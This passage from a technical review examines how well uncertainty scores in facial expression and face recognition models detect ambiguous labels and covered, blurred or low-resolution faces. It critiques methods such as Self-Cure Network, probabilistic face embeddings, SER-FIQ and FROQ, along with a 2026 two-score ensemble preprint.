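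The method clearly helps with bad labels. Wang and colleagues replaced 30% of the training labels in RAF-DB, a collection of faces from the web, with random wrong ones. A network trained from scratch on these labels reached an accuracy of 46.8% without the method and 60.6% with it. For a network already trained on face recognition, accuracy rose less, from 75.3% to 77.5%.

Zhang, Wang and Deng (2021), in *Relative Uncertainty Learning for Facial Expression Recognition*, argue that a network can spoil such weights by memorising the bad labels, after which those images no longer cause conflicts and get high weights again. Their own method compares images in pairs with different labels. Take an obvious angry face and an unclear sad one:

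1. The network computes features and an uncertainty value for each face.
2. It rescales the two values so that they sum to 1.
3. It blends the features, using the rescaled values as weights.
4. It tries to recover both labels from the blend, and the loss adds up the two errors.

The angry face is recognisable even when it makes up a small part of the blend, so the loss falls when the sad face gets the larger share. The sad face, as the harder image, therefore gets the higher uncertainty. The network can't give every image a low uncertainty, because lowering it for one image in a pair raises it for the other.

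Zhang and colleagues then withheld the most uncertain test images from RAF-DB and measured accuracy on the rest:

| Method | None withheld | 10% withheld | 20% withheld | 30% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Cure Network | 87.4% | 86.9% | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| Relative uncertainty learning | 89.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 97.4% |

These figures imply that relative uncertainty learning mislabelled about 45% of the tenth of images it withheld, compared with 11% of all the test images. The Self-Cure network mislabelled about 8% of the tenth with the lowest weights, compared with 13% overall, so a reviewer would have found more mistakes by picking images at random than by checking those with low weights. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and Wang and colleagues designed their weight to improve training rather than to screen new images. On FER2013, the older version of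 FER+ with one label per face, however, withholding the 30% of images with the lowest Self-Cure weights raised accuracy slightly, from 72.7% to 75.8%.

A further experiment suggests that the blending is responsible for much of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and used the uncertainty values to weight the loss directly, withholding a tenth of the images raised accuracy only from 88.8% to 89.3%. With blending, the score also found mistakes outside facial expressions. *Relative Uncertainty Learning for Facial Expression Recognition Supplementary Material* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the network misclassified 53 of the 104 most uncertain images but fewer than 5% of the test images overall.

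### A wrong label on a clear face

All of this concerns errors against a given label. Treating such weights as a measure of ambiguity is circular, because training rewards a low weight when the label conflicts with the prediction, and researchers then interpret the low weight as a sign that the image is ambiguous. An ambiguous face can cause a conflict, but so can an annotator's slip on a clear face or a mistake by the network.

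Wang and colleagues trained on RAF-DB with a tenth of the labels deliberately made wrong and showed the weights of several faces. The weights were high with the original labels and low with the wrong ones. They rose again after the network replaced the wrong labels, although the pictures were the same throughout.

Training can also miss an ambiguous expression. If an annotator labels the wide-eyed photograph as fear and the network also favours fear, there is no conflict to lower the photograph's weight, even though half of all viewers might call the expression surprise.

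The problem is less severe for new images. Self-Cure Network and relative uncertainty learning compute their scores from the image alone, so a new face scores as uncertain because it resembles training faces that were hard to fit. Random labelling mistakes on clear faces can't be predicted from the image and should partly average out, as long as the network doesn't memorise them. But if annotators regularly mislabelled a certain kind of clear face, new faces of that kind would also score as uncertain.

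Wang and colleagues state that only wrong labels can be analysed quantitatively, and their evidence about the images themselves is ten low-weight examples. They report that low-quality or occluded faces were more likely to get low weights but, like Ghandeharioun and colleagues, they give no rates for these or other faces.

### A survey of 50 volunteers

In *Dive into Ambiguity*, She, Hu and colleagues (2021) asked 50 volunteers to label the expressions on two randomly chosen AffectNet faces. For one face, which AffectNet labels as anger, the most common answer was neutral. For the other, the two most common answers were only 20 percentage points apart. A single label describes neither face well, so the researchers tried to recover the alternative labels from the data, using a technique they call latent distribution mining.

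During training, the network has an extra branch for each expression, and each branch learns only from images labelled with other expressions. If a crying baby is mislabelled neutral, the network passes the image to the neutral branch, which must divide its probability among the other expressions and will probably favour sadness. The main branch then learns from both the original label and the neutral branch's prediction.

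A separate module determines how much to rely on the original label. For each label, it calculates the average similarity between the image's features and those of the images in the same batch with that label. It then combines these similarities with the image's own label to produce a confidence value. A face labelled neutral that resembles the sad faces should get a low value, which reduces the influence of its original label.

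The circularity is explicit here because the module takes the given label as part of its input. It measures whether a label fits an image, so it could help someone clean a collection of labelled faces, but it can't screen new images that have no label. She et al. remove the module and the extra branches once training ends.

The volunteers also labelled 20 faces from RAF-DB and AffectNet, and She and colleagues describe their votes as qualitatively consistent with the distributions from the extra branches. Before comparing the two, they set the votes for the original label to zero and rescaled the rest, because the branches don't output that label. If a face labelled fear gets 45 votes for fear and 5 for surprise, it ends up with 100% surprise, and so does a face labelled fear that gets 25 votes for each. The comparison can therefore show which alternative people chose, but not how many chose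 it. She and colleagues did not compare the confidence value itself with the votes, although 50 votes per face would have allowed a correlation well above the limit for three or ten votes.

A later method in the same line, described in *Prior-based Objective Inference Mining Potential Uncertainty for Facial Expression Recognition* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), tries to make the second opinion less dependent on annotators. It trains part of a network to detect muscle movements that usually accompany each expression, such as a wrinkled nose for disgust. To show why this is needed, the paper reports votes from 20 volunteers, most of whom chose happiness for a face labelled surprise. But AffectNet and similar collections don't record muscle movements, so the method derives its training targets from the image's expression label, and a face wrongly labelled disgust also gets a wrinkled nose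 as its target. The method softens the targets slightly to limit the damage, and the network shares what it learns between different parts of the face, but the original label still influences the supposedly objective opinion.

### Training on the votes themselves

If several people have labelled each image, a network can learn the vote shares directly. This is label distribution learning, and both Barsoum and colleagues and Ghandeharioun used it on FER+. Let $q_c$ be the share of votes for label $c$ and $p_c$ the predicted probability. The usual loss is the cross-entropy between them:

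$$-\sum_c q_c \log p_c = H(q) + \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the votes, which the network can't change. The second is zero only when the prediction equals the vote shares. A network that minimises this loss will give fear and surprise 0.5 each if the votes for such faces split evenly between them. The entropy of its prediction is then an estimate of how much people disagree.

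Training on the majority label instead makes a network's confidence depend on the number of votes per face. Suppose 60% of a large population would call each of many similar faces fear and 40% would call it surprise. With ten votes per face, fear wins on about 79% of the faces without a tie. With a hundred votes, it wins on about 98%. A network trained only on the winning labels should therefore give fear a probability of about 0.79 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, even though people disagree about the faces just as much in both.

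Vote shares avoid this, and having few voters does less harm in training than in testing. Ten votes may misrepresent one face, but in training the errors tend to cancel out over many similar faces. In testing, researchers correlate a score with the votes for individual images, so the errors still limit the correlation, even for a network that has learned the true shares.

The network learns a typical pattern of votes for images like those in its training set. As with a learned variance, the loss doesn't constrain its output for unfamiliar images such as drawings. An output of 0.5 each for fear and surprise is also hard to interpret by itself, because the network may have learned that people split over such faces, or it may be unable to tell the two expressions apart. Comparing several separately trained networks can reveal some of what they haven't learned, but training on votes doesn't.

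### Calibration when more than one answer is reasonable

Methods that average several predictions can also spread probability over more than one expression, even when each image has a single training label. Matin and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Hey Human, If your Facial Emotions are Uncertain*, tested this on FER+ with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of whole units. They used three network designs and up to 15 runs or ensemble members. Accuracy improved by about 2% to 4%, but calibration error rose as they added runs or members, whereas it usually falls on other image collections.

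Matin and Valdenegro-Toro think the probabilities were getting closer to the human votes, while the calibration measure counted only one answer per face as correct. This is plausible, because a prediction that matches divided votes looks underconfident when judged by the majority label. But averaging predictions that disagree spreads out the probability even when people agree, so the average could be more spread out than the votes. FER+ has votes for every test image, and comparing them all with the predictions would help decide between the two explanations. The paper shows votes and predictions side by side only for the five most uncertain images from each design.

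The later *FER-C* benchmark (Neo and Chen, 2023) changes the test labels instead. Neo and Chen report that expression models are poorly calibrated, especially on altered images, and argue that a test label should become less certain as an image gets harder to see. They start with the original label and give some of its probability to expressions with similar valence and arousal. They then spread the probability further the more the alteration reduces visibility. Of the five methods they tested, those of She and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did best on both original and altered images.

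These softer labels come from a formula rather than from new votes, although Neo and Chen base part of the formula on studies of human vision. A model that matches the labels fits the formula's assumptions about how quickly people become unsure as a face gets harder to see. Testing whether it also matches people's judgments would require a large enough group of people to label the altered faces.

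## Do uncertainty scores find covered, blurred and low-resolution faces?

Most of the evidence comes from face recognition, where a system decides whether two pictures show the same person. A network turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space. Training moves embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people apart. The system usually compares two faces by calculating the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

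A face recognition system can wrongly match images of two different people or fail to match two images of the same person. Most of the people it compares were not in its training data, so it has no fixed list of labels and no label probabilities from which to compute an entropy. Researchers instead look for signs of uncertainty in the embedding.

### Quality as usefulness for matching

In biometrics, the quality of a face image usually means how useful it is for recognising the person. *DifFIQA* (Babnik, Peer and Štruc, 2023) distinguishes this from the visual quality people perceive. A recogniser may identify someone from the eyes even when a hand covers the mouth, and that picture should then get a high quality score. For an expression classifier, the same hand could hide most of the evidence. A wide smile can make the expression clear but lower the quality score, since *SER-FIQ* (Terhörst,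 Kolf and colleagues, 2020) lists expression among the factors that make recognition less accurate. A score that works well for recognition could therefore be misleading for expression classification in both cases.

The standard test of a quality score is an error-versus-discard curve:

1. Score every image in a test collection.
2. Remove the images with the worst scores, for instance the worst 5%.
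3. Measure the share of same-person pairs that the system misses among the remaining images, at a fixed rate of false matches (often one in 1,000 different-person pairs).
4. Repeat with a larger share removed, and plot the results.

Suppose a system misses 100 of 1,000 same-person pairs, an error of 10%. If removing the worst tenth of the images leaves 820 pairs and the system misses 41 of them, the error falls to 5%. Removing images at random would leave it near 10%.

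*FROQ* (Babnik, Jain and colleagues, 2025) summarises each curve by the area under it up to 20% removed, scaled so that a value of 0.8 means the average error over that range was 20% below the error with nothing removed. A value of 1 means no average improvement.

Terhörst and colleagues used such curves to test three measures of image quality that were not designed for faces. Removing the images that these measures rated worst usually increased the matching error on the rest. Visible image quality was therefore a poor guide to how useful an image was for matching.

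A falling curve shows that images with low scores tend to cause errors, but not what is wrong with them. The faces could be covered, blurred or turned to the side. To test whether a score responds to a particular defect, researchers need images that they know have that defect.

### Why two unreadable faces can match

Shi and Jain (2019), in *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, took one high-quality photograph of each person in LFW, a collection of faces from the web, and added increasing amounts of blur, random noise or covering. As the damage increased, an ordinary recognition network's similarity score for an original and its damaged version fell towards 0, so the system would miss the match. The score for damaged images of different people rose towards 1, so the system would confidently declare a false match.

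Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, found that the embeddings of unrecognisable faces gather in a region of their own, rather than between those of the people they could be. They took 10,000 faces from a training collection and damaged a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation, other distortions or covering. A clustering program, which groups embeddings by distance, put unrecognisable faces into one cluster more than a hundred times larger than any other. The same thing happened with faces that a detector had found in ordinary photographs, with no damage added.

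The cluster contains covered, blurred, dark and low-resolution faces, whereas in ordinary image collections blurred pictures tend to form one group and dark pictures another. Deng and colleagues suggest that these faces group together because recognising people requires fine distinctions. Any kind of damage can remove all of those distinctions.

They turned the finding into a quality score. Let $f$ be the embedding of a face, scaled to length 1, and $f_{UI}$ the average embedding of the unrecognisable faces, also scaled to length 1. The score is

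$$e = 1 - \langle f_{UI}, f \rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the cosine similarity. A face with a similarity of 0.1 to the centre of the cluster scores 0.9, while one with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.3. The score needs no quality labels and no further training. Using a different collection to locate the centre barely moved it, and the researchers could reuse one set of unrecognisable images with other recognition networks.

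They tested the score on single images from IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames of celebrities. If either face in a pair scored below 0.6, the system counted the pair as two different people. At a false-match rate of one in 100,000, the results were:

| Score used to reject pairs | Same-person pairs missed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.4% |
| FaceQnet, a network trained to predict quality | 45.4% |
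| SER-FIQ, the dropout method of Terhörst and colleagues | 20.2% |
| Distance from the unrecognisable cluster | 18.9% |

Rejecting more pairs reduces the number of missed matches because the system can then use a lower similarity threshold. Without the rule, the threshold must be very high to avoid matching unreadable faces of different people. The rule removes most of those false matches, so the system can lower the threshold and accept more clear pairs that it previously missed. The comparison does not unduly favour the new score, because Deng and colleagues chose its threshold on a separate collection but tried many thresholds for the other two methods and reported the best results.

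Weighting video frames by their score improves accuracy little when nearly every face is readable. On YouTubeFaces, 99% of the frames scored above 0.8, and the weighting raised accuracy only from 96.62% to 96.64%.

This is strong evidence that an embedding contains information about severe damage. But covered and blurred faces lie in the same cluster, so a reviewer can't tell from a short distance to its centre which defect a face has. Partly covered faces that remain recognisable may lie far from the cluster and so not be flagged. Deng and colleagues did not report what share of covered faces fell below 0.6.

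### Very low resolution

Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, used the unrecognisable cluster to handle faces only about 16 to 32 pixels across. The distances from this cluster to faces in TinyFace, a collection of such images, had two separate peaks. Many faces were close to the cluster, while others at similarly low resolution were far from it, so low resolution alone does not make a face unrecognisable.

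Their score also takes the person's identity into account during training:

$$\xi = d_{UI} \times \frac{d_N}{d_P}$$

Here $d_{UI}$, $d_N$ and $d_P$ are the face's distances from the unrecognisable cluster, the nearest other person and the right person. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to $d_P$ to avoid division by zero. A face with distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 scores 2.4. A face with distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.15, because it is near the cluster and closer to someone else than to the right person. The right person isn't known for a new image, so part of the network learns to predict the score from the picture alone.

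Chai and colleagues tested it on 20,888 same-person pairs and 50,000 different-person pairs from TinyFace. The error fell gradually as they removed the images with the lowest scores, and the curve compared favourably with those of other methods. They also show several good images that got very low scores from other methods. These examples illustrate possible false alarms but don't show how often they happen.

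One part of the training could interfere with flagging. An additional loss trains the network to move hard faces away from the unrecognisable cluster and raise their predicted scores. This helps if the faces become easier to recognise, and the loss on its own raised accuracy on TinyFace from 70.3% to 71.3%. But if a score rises more than recognition improves, an unreadable face could pass the threshold. Chai and colleagues limit this risk by also training the predicted score to match the one calculated from the distances.

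### A variance for every feature

Distance from the cluster gives one number per image. A probabilistic face embedding describes uncertainty in more detail because the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each feature, meaning each number in the embedding. A picture with blurred eyes might then have high variance for features that depend on the eyes and low variance for others.

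To compare two images, Shi and Jain take each feature $l$ in turn. Let $\delta_l$ be the difference between the two means and $v_l$ the sum of the two variances. The matching score is

$$s = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{l}\left(\frac{\delta_l^2}{v_l} + \log v_l\right) - \text{constant}$$

A higher score means stronger evidence for a match. Dividing by the variances makes differences in uncertain features count less. The logarithm lowers the score when the variances are large, even if the means agree. With a single feature, and leaving out the constant, four pairs might score as follows:

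| Pair | Difference between means | Variances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clear images, similar features | 0.1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Two clear images, different features | 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.01 | −4.29 |
| One clear image and one blurred | 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Two blurred images, identical features | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.00 |

An ordinary distance would rank the two blurred images first, because their means are identical. With the variances included, the two similar clear images score higher than the blurred pair. The mixed pair's means differ as much as those of the two clearly different faces, but it gets a middling score because one of its images provides little evidence.

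Shi and Jain kept the original recognition network fixed and trained a small added network to predict the variances. They trained it on pairs of images of the same person, rewarding high scores for each pair. The loss makes the same trade-off as Kendall and Gal's learned-variance loss, with the distance between two images in place of the prediction error. Nobody labelled images as blurred or covered, so the variance reflects whatever made the recognition network represent images of the same person differently.

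When Shi and Jain repeated their damage experiment with the new score, damaged images of different people still became more alike, but they scored lower than most genuine matches. On IJB-C, where the system compares sets of images, the share of missed matches at a false-match rate of one in 100,000 fell from 29.9% to 10.4%. This drop reflects both better matching and better averaging within each set, so it does not measure only how well the system flags poor images.

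In a test of flagging, the least certain images were removed from LFW and from IJB-A, an earlier and smaller collection than IJB-C. The learned variance predicted matching accuracy better than a face detector's confidence did. This is plausible because detecting a face and identifying it need different evidence. A detector may assign high confidence to a blurred face that nobody could identify.

They also used a separate network to reconstruct faces from embeddings sampled according to the predicted variances. For one low-quality image, the thick eyebrows visible in the original stayed the same across the reconstructions, while the shape of the eyes varied. Per-feature uncertainty could in principle help locate missing evidence, but a few reconstructed faces are not enough to show that it does so reliably.

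### Repeated embeddings and learned scales

SER-FIQ applies Monte Carlo dropout to embeddings. Terhörst and colleagues run an image through the network $m = 100$ times with different units switched off, then measure the distance $d$ between every pair of embeddings:

$$q = 2\,\text{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)\right)$$

The sum, multiplied by $2/m^2$, is almost exactly the average distance between the embeddings. Applying the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to the negative of this value and doubling the result gives a quality score between 0 and 1. An average distance of 0 gives a quality of 1, a distance of 0.2 gives about 0.90, and 1 gives about 0.54.

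In the version that reuses the recogniser, dropout acts only between the last two layers, so a mistake in the earlier layers is present in every run. The 2019 expression study has a similar limitation. If blur moves an image firmly into the unrecognisable cluster, all the runs could also agree and give it a high quality score. The IJB-C results in the paper by Deng and colleagues suggest that this is too rare to ruin the method, since rejecting pairs by their SER-FIQ scores cut the missed matches by more than half.

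Terhörst and colleagues compared SER-FIQ with six other methods on LFW and Adience, two collections of faces photographed in uncontrolled conditions. The version of SER-FIQ that used the same recogniser for matching and scoring quality did best in nearly every test. A commercial quality program worked well with an older recogniser, FaceNet, but removing the images it rated worst did not help a newer one, ArcFace. An image's usefulness depends on the recogniser, so a quality score may need retesting when the recogniser changes.

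The repeated runs also take time. In a speed comparison by Babnik and colleagues, SER-FIQ took about 118 milliseconds per image, while several trained methods took around 10 milliseconds or less.

*ScaleFace* (Kail, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2022) avoids repeated runs by learning to predict one confidence value per image. It starts from the training loss of ArcFace, which compares each embedding with a typical embedding for every person in the training data. ArcFace multiplies these similarities by a fixed number, originally 64, before the softmax. *ScaleFace* adds a small network that chooses the multiplier for each image, and this multiplier is the confidence value. It works much like the weight in Self-Cure Network, so training raises it for images like those the face recognition network identifies correctly and lowers it for images like those it gets wrong.

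Kail and colleagues tested the multiplier on Cross-pose LFW, where the two images of a person differ strongly in head position. They rejected the 20% of pairs with the highest uncertainty and allowed false matches on 1% of different-person pairs:

| Score used to reject pairs | Same-person pairs matched |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Length of the embedding | 92.6% |
| Variance from a probabilistic embedding | 92.6% |
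| Learned scale | 94.5% |

The length of the embedding before rescaling gives most of the benefit and needs no extra training. The learned scale adds about two percentage points, and it also did best on IJB-C, where Kail and colleagues averaged the matching rate as they rejected between none and half of the pairs. At a false-match rate of one in 10,000, the learned scale reached 0.934 of the best possible result, compared with 0.920 for the variance and 0.808 for random rejection.

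Kail and colleagues visually compared five random images from the most uncertain tenth with five from the least uncertain tenth. The uncertain images were blurred, dark or showed only part of the face. Random selection makes these examples more representative than images chosen for their extreme scores, but five images are too few to estimate a detection rate. The main test concerned head position, so it provides little evidence about covering or blur.

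### What the covering patches do in FROQ

*FROQ* uses artificially covered faces, but not to teach a network what a covered face looks like. Babnik and colleagues use them to choose which parts of an existing recogniser to observe:

1. Take 500 faces and reduce the quality of a third of them.
2. Compare each image's embedding with the embeddings of a mirrored copy, a slightly noisy copy and copies with small black squares over different areas.
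3. Average the similarities for each kind of change, then average the three results to get a quality label.
4. Find the layers of the recogniser whose output size best matches the ranking of these labels.
5. For a new image, average the output sizes of the chosen layers.

The square patches are 14 pixels wide and the image is 112 pixels wide, so there are 64 covered copies. The last step only requires running the recogniser as usual, so scoring takes about 11 milliseconds. This works because recognisers learn mainly from fairly good images and tend to respond more strongly to them.

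The patch test measures how much an embedding depends on each small area of the image, not whether something already covers the face. If a person wears a mask, a black square on the mask may change the embedding very little, while a square over an eye may change it a lot because the eyes provide much of the remaining evidence. The masked face could therefore get a higher or lower label than the same face without a mask, depending on which effect is larger. Babnik and colleagues did not test *FROQ* on faces labelled as covered or uncovered.

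Leaving out the degraded images in step 1 worsened one recogniser's average discard result over eight test collections from 0.788 to 0.861. Anyone calibrating a similar score should therefore include images with the kinds of damage they expect to find.

### Blur and pose affect the scores differently

The test collections let readers compare some types of difficulty. CFP-FP pairs frontal faces with profiles, while XQLFW images differ greatly in blur, resolution and noise. The table shows Babnik and colleagues' results with the ArcFace recogniser; lower values are better. It includes eDifFIQA(L), the trained method with the best average for ArcFace.

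| Method | Profiles (CFP-FP) | Blur, resolution and noise (XQLFW) | LFW | Average of eight collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SER-FIQ | 0.539 | 0.828 | 0.982 | 0.805 |
| FaceQAN | 0.457 | 0.883 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| FROQ | 0.571 | 0.805 | 0.746 | 0.783 |
| eDifFIQA(L) | 0.497 | 0.810 | 0.751 | 0.758 |

All four scores reduced error on XQLFW, by an average of 12% to 20%, so they find some of the images that are hard to match because of blur, low resolution or noise. They reduced error on profiles much more, by 43% to 54%. The comparison is inexact because the collections differ in how many images have the defect and how errors are distributed among them. It still shows that a method can have a good average largely because it finds faces turned away from the camera.

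SER-FIQ barely reduced error on LFW in this comparison, although its developers had reported good results there. Newer recognisers make almost no errors on LFW, so the few that remain may determine the whole curve.

FaceQAN shows how head position can outweigh sharpness. Babnik, Peer and Štruc (2022), in *FaceQAN*, calculate small changes to an image that are meant to move its embedding as far as possible. If the embedding moves easily, the image gets a lower score. They then multiply the result by the similarity between the embeddings of the face and its mirror image:

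$$Q = \left[\frac{\mu_S+1}{2}\,(1-\sigma_S)\,s_f\right]^p$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average similarity between the original and the altered images, $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of those similarities and $s_f$ is the similarity to the mirror image. The power $p$ spreads out the scores without changing their order.

Suppose a sharp face in profile has an average similarity of 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a mirror similarity of 0.5, which makes the value inside the brackets about 0.45. For a blurred frontal face with an average similarity of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mirror similarity of 0.9, the value is about 0.65. The formula would rank the blurred face higher, which could be right for recognition but would puzzle someone looking for blurred images.

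*DifFIQA* also uses a mirrored copy. It adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a generative model, and measures how much the embedding changes at both stages. It repeats this with the mirrored face so that head position affects the result. In both methods, a hand over one cheek could make the face less symmetrical and lower the score, but the mirror comparison may miss a mask across the mouth because the mask is symmetrical.

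### Separate measures for separate defects

Someone who wants to find covered faces can use software that detects covering directly. Terhörst and colleagues describe an older approach, used in the standards ISO/IEC 19794-5 and ICAO 9303, that treats pose, lighting and occlusion as separate aspects of an image. ISO/IEC 29794-5 also has separate measures for individual defects, and the open-source program OFIQ calculates such measures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests how well software detects specific image defects.

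This approach makes a result easier to act on, because each defect has its own remedy. It is also easier to test. Using faces that people have labelled as covered or uncovered, researchers can calculate a covering detector's AUROC, detection rate and false-alarm rate. They could do the same for any uncertainty score, but the recognition studies measure matching error instead.

A separate detector finds only the defects it was built to find. An overall score can also respond to an unexpected combination, such as slight blur in a dark image, even if neither would cause trouble alone. Babnik and colleagues describe CLIB-FIQA, which combines the two approaches by training on labels for individual factors, including blur, occlusion and lighting, to estimate overall quality. In their comparison with ArcFace, its average was 0.759, almost the same as the best result.

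Landmark models, which predict the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, can help show where in a face the problem is. One of them, LUVLi, predicts whether each point is visible separately from how uncertain its position is. A model can often estimate the position of a hidden mouth from the rest of the face, so the position uncertainty may be modest. The visibility estimate is a more direct warning for an expression classifier, because the mouth's position does not show whether it is smiling.

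## Can two scores separate an ambiguous expression from a damaged or unfamiliar image?

An ambiguous face and an unusable picture need different treatment. A program should report both readings of the wide-eyed photograph, because a second photograph of the same expression would be just as ambiguous. If noise has ruined a picture, the program should reject it or request another. A threshold on a single uncertainty score can't tell the two images apart when both score high. A program might instead use the aleatoric score to find ambiguous faces and the epistemic score to find pictures unlike the training data.

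### Five networks and three outcomes

Inoshita and Ueno built and tested such a system in a preprint from June 2026. They started with DINOv2, a vision network already trained on unlabelled pictures, and trained five copies of it on FER+, each with a different random seed and order of images. The copies learned only the majority label of each face. For a new image, the system computes both scores from the five predictions and applies two thresholds in order:

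1. If the epistemic score is above its threshold, reject the image and leave it to a person.
2. Otherwise, if the aleatoric score is above its threshold, report the expression as ambiguous.
3. Otherwise, accept the label with the highest probability.

An image with two high scores is therefore rejected. Inoshita and Ueno chose this order so that unusable images would not pass as ambiguous faces.

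They tested the aleatoric score against the human votes on 3,563 FER+ test images. To test the epistemic score, they damaged the same images in eleven ways, each at five severities. The five core types were Gaussian noise, blur, a patch over the centre, changed brightness and pixelation. The other six were two more kinds of noise, motion blur, changed contrast, JPEG compression and elastic distortion.

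### What each score responded to

Aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.657 with annotator disagreement. This looks much better than the 0.301 from 2019, but that was a Pearson correlation, and the new networks were far more accurate. Epistemic uncertainty also correlated with disagreement, at 0.586. The test faces came from the same collection as the training faces, so a score that responded only to unfamiliar images should have correlated weakly with disagreement. The aleatoric score identified the most disputed faces with an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.861 for the epistemic score.

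A single network trained on the vote shares did slightly better than either, with a rank correlation of 0.671 and an AUROC of 0.910. Inoshita and Ueno point out that this network had an advantage, since the ensemble wasn't trained on the votes. Even so, someone who has votes for training and only wants to find ambiguous expressions doesn't need five networks. But the single network was nearly useless for finding damaged images, with an AUROC of 0.526.

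On damaged images at the highest severity, the epistemic score had an average AUROC of 0.699 over the five core types. The maximum probability of a single network, the simplest alternative, reached 0.663. The difference depends heavily on the damage:

| Damage at the highest severity | Epistemic AUROC minus single-network AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | +0.111 |
| Gaussian noise | +0.077 |
| Blur | +0.034 |
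| Brightness | +0.002 (could be chance) |
| Patch over the centre | −0.042 |

Over all eleven types, the averages were 0.588 and 0.547. Elastic distortion was close to undetectable, at 0.504.

The more important comparison is between the two scores from the same five networks. Averaged over the corruptions, the epistemic score detected damage with an AUROC of 0.599, and the aleatoric score with 0.587. Each score did better than the other at its own task, but the epistemic score's lead on damage was only about 0.01. Inoshita and Ueno acknowledge that both scores rise when an image is damaged and claim only that each responds more to its own target.

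The paper also reports that, on 176 images most FER+ annotators called "not a face", the average epistemic score was 0.232, compared with 0.104 on ordinary faces, and the AUROC was 0.754. On 81 images voted "unknown", the average aleatoric score was 0.555, compared with 0.245. Both results go in the expected direction. They would be better evidence of separation if the paper also gave the aleatoric score for the non-faces and the epistemic score for the "unknown" images, because both scores may have risen in both groups. Annotators may also choose "unknown" because a picture is too poor to read, rather than because the expression is ambiguous.

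The epistemic score barely distinguished FER+ faces from 3,068 RAF-DB faces that the researchers had converted to the FER+ format (AUROC 0.538). Inoshita and Ueno consider this desirable because, by a statistical measure of distance, RAF-DB was less than half as far from FER+ as a set of very noisy images was. But accuracy fell from about 86% on FER+ to 71% on RAF-DB, so the error rate doubled. Some of this increase may come from differences in how the two collections were labelled. If the rest is real, the networks made many more mistakes on the RAF-DB faces, and the score was of little use in detecting the problem.

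### Why covered faces are a problem for this approach

The score calculated from five networks with a decomposition formula was worse at finding covered faces than the confidence of one network. For the patch over the centre of the picture, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.053 to −0.032, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A patch may hide the same evidence from all five networks, leaving them with the same low-confidence prediction. Because their predictions don't differ, the epistemic score stays low. This would explain the result, though Inoshita and Ueno did not test it.

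The formula also has a ceiling, as de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, explain. Total uncertainty over $C$ labels can't exceed $\log_2 C$ bits, so

$$\text{epistemic} \leq \log_2 C - \text{aleatoric}$$

With eight expressions, the limit is 3 bits. If an image leaves every network completely undecided, the aleatoric score is 3 bits and the epistemic score must be zero, however strange the image is. The limit probably didn't hold down the epistemic scores here, because the average aleatoric score was only 0.555 even on the "unknown" images.

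A more basic problem would remain even with better networks. De Jong and colleagues give the example of an object that is completely hidden in a picture. Its aleatoric uncertainty should be high because no model or person could identify it, and the remedy is to take a new picture. In Inoshita and Ueno's system, however, high aleatoric uncertainty means that the expression is ambiguous and the image can be kept. If both scores worked exactly as defined, the system would report a face hidden behind a hand as an ambiguous expression.

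This follows from the definitions, since more training data would not reveal what is behind the hand or settle whether the wide-eyed face shows fear or surprise. Two perfect scores could separate a drawing from the wide-eyed face. A system would need something else, such as a detector for covered faces, to separate the hand-covered face from the wide-eyed one.

### Checking the claim about ambiguous faces

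The paper's main practical claim is that a system with two scores keeps about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as a system with one. Inoshita and Ueno mixed equal numbers of clean and damaged images, set each threshold to reject 70% of the damaged ones, and counted how many ambiguous clean faces remained. The last row of the table shows the result of rejecting images at random.

| Score used for rejection | Damaged images rejected | Ambiguous clean faces kept |
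|---|---|---|
| Single-network confidence | 70% | 9.8% |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 70% | 18.0% |
| None (random rejection) | 70% | 30% |

The ratio of 1.8 is correct, but both scores do worse than chance on this measure. To reject 70% of the damaged images, the epistemic threshold also rejects 82% of the ambiguous clean faces, whereas random rejection would reject about 70% of them. Random rejection would be useless in practice because it would also discard 70% of the clear, undamaged faces, but the comparison shows how far the epistemic score is from keeping ambiguous faces while removing damaged images.

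The result isn't specific to the 70% threshold. Over all thresholds, the AUROC was 0.424 for the epistemic score and 0.376 for single-network confidence. A randomly chosen damaged image therefore has a higher epistemic score than a randomly chosen ambiguous clean face only 42.4% of the time, so the ambiguous face usually counts as the more "unfamiliar" of the two.

This can happen even though damage raises the score. Five networks will probably still agree about a broad smile with some noise on it. They may well disagree about a clean face that could show fear or surprise, particularly because each learned a single label for every such face. The damaged half of the mixture contains many easy expressions, and damage apparently raises their scores less than ambiguity raises the score of a clean face.

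Inoshita and Ueno also trained a small classifier to make the decision from seven measurements, including both scores, the highest probability and the spread across networks. They trained it on noise, blur and covering, then tested it on brightness and pixelation, which it had not seen. Its AUROC was 0.476, better than the epistemic score (0.431) and single-network confidence (0.377), but still below the 0.5 expected from chance.

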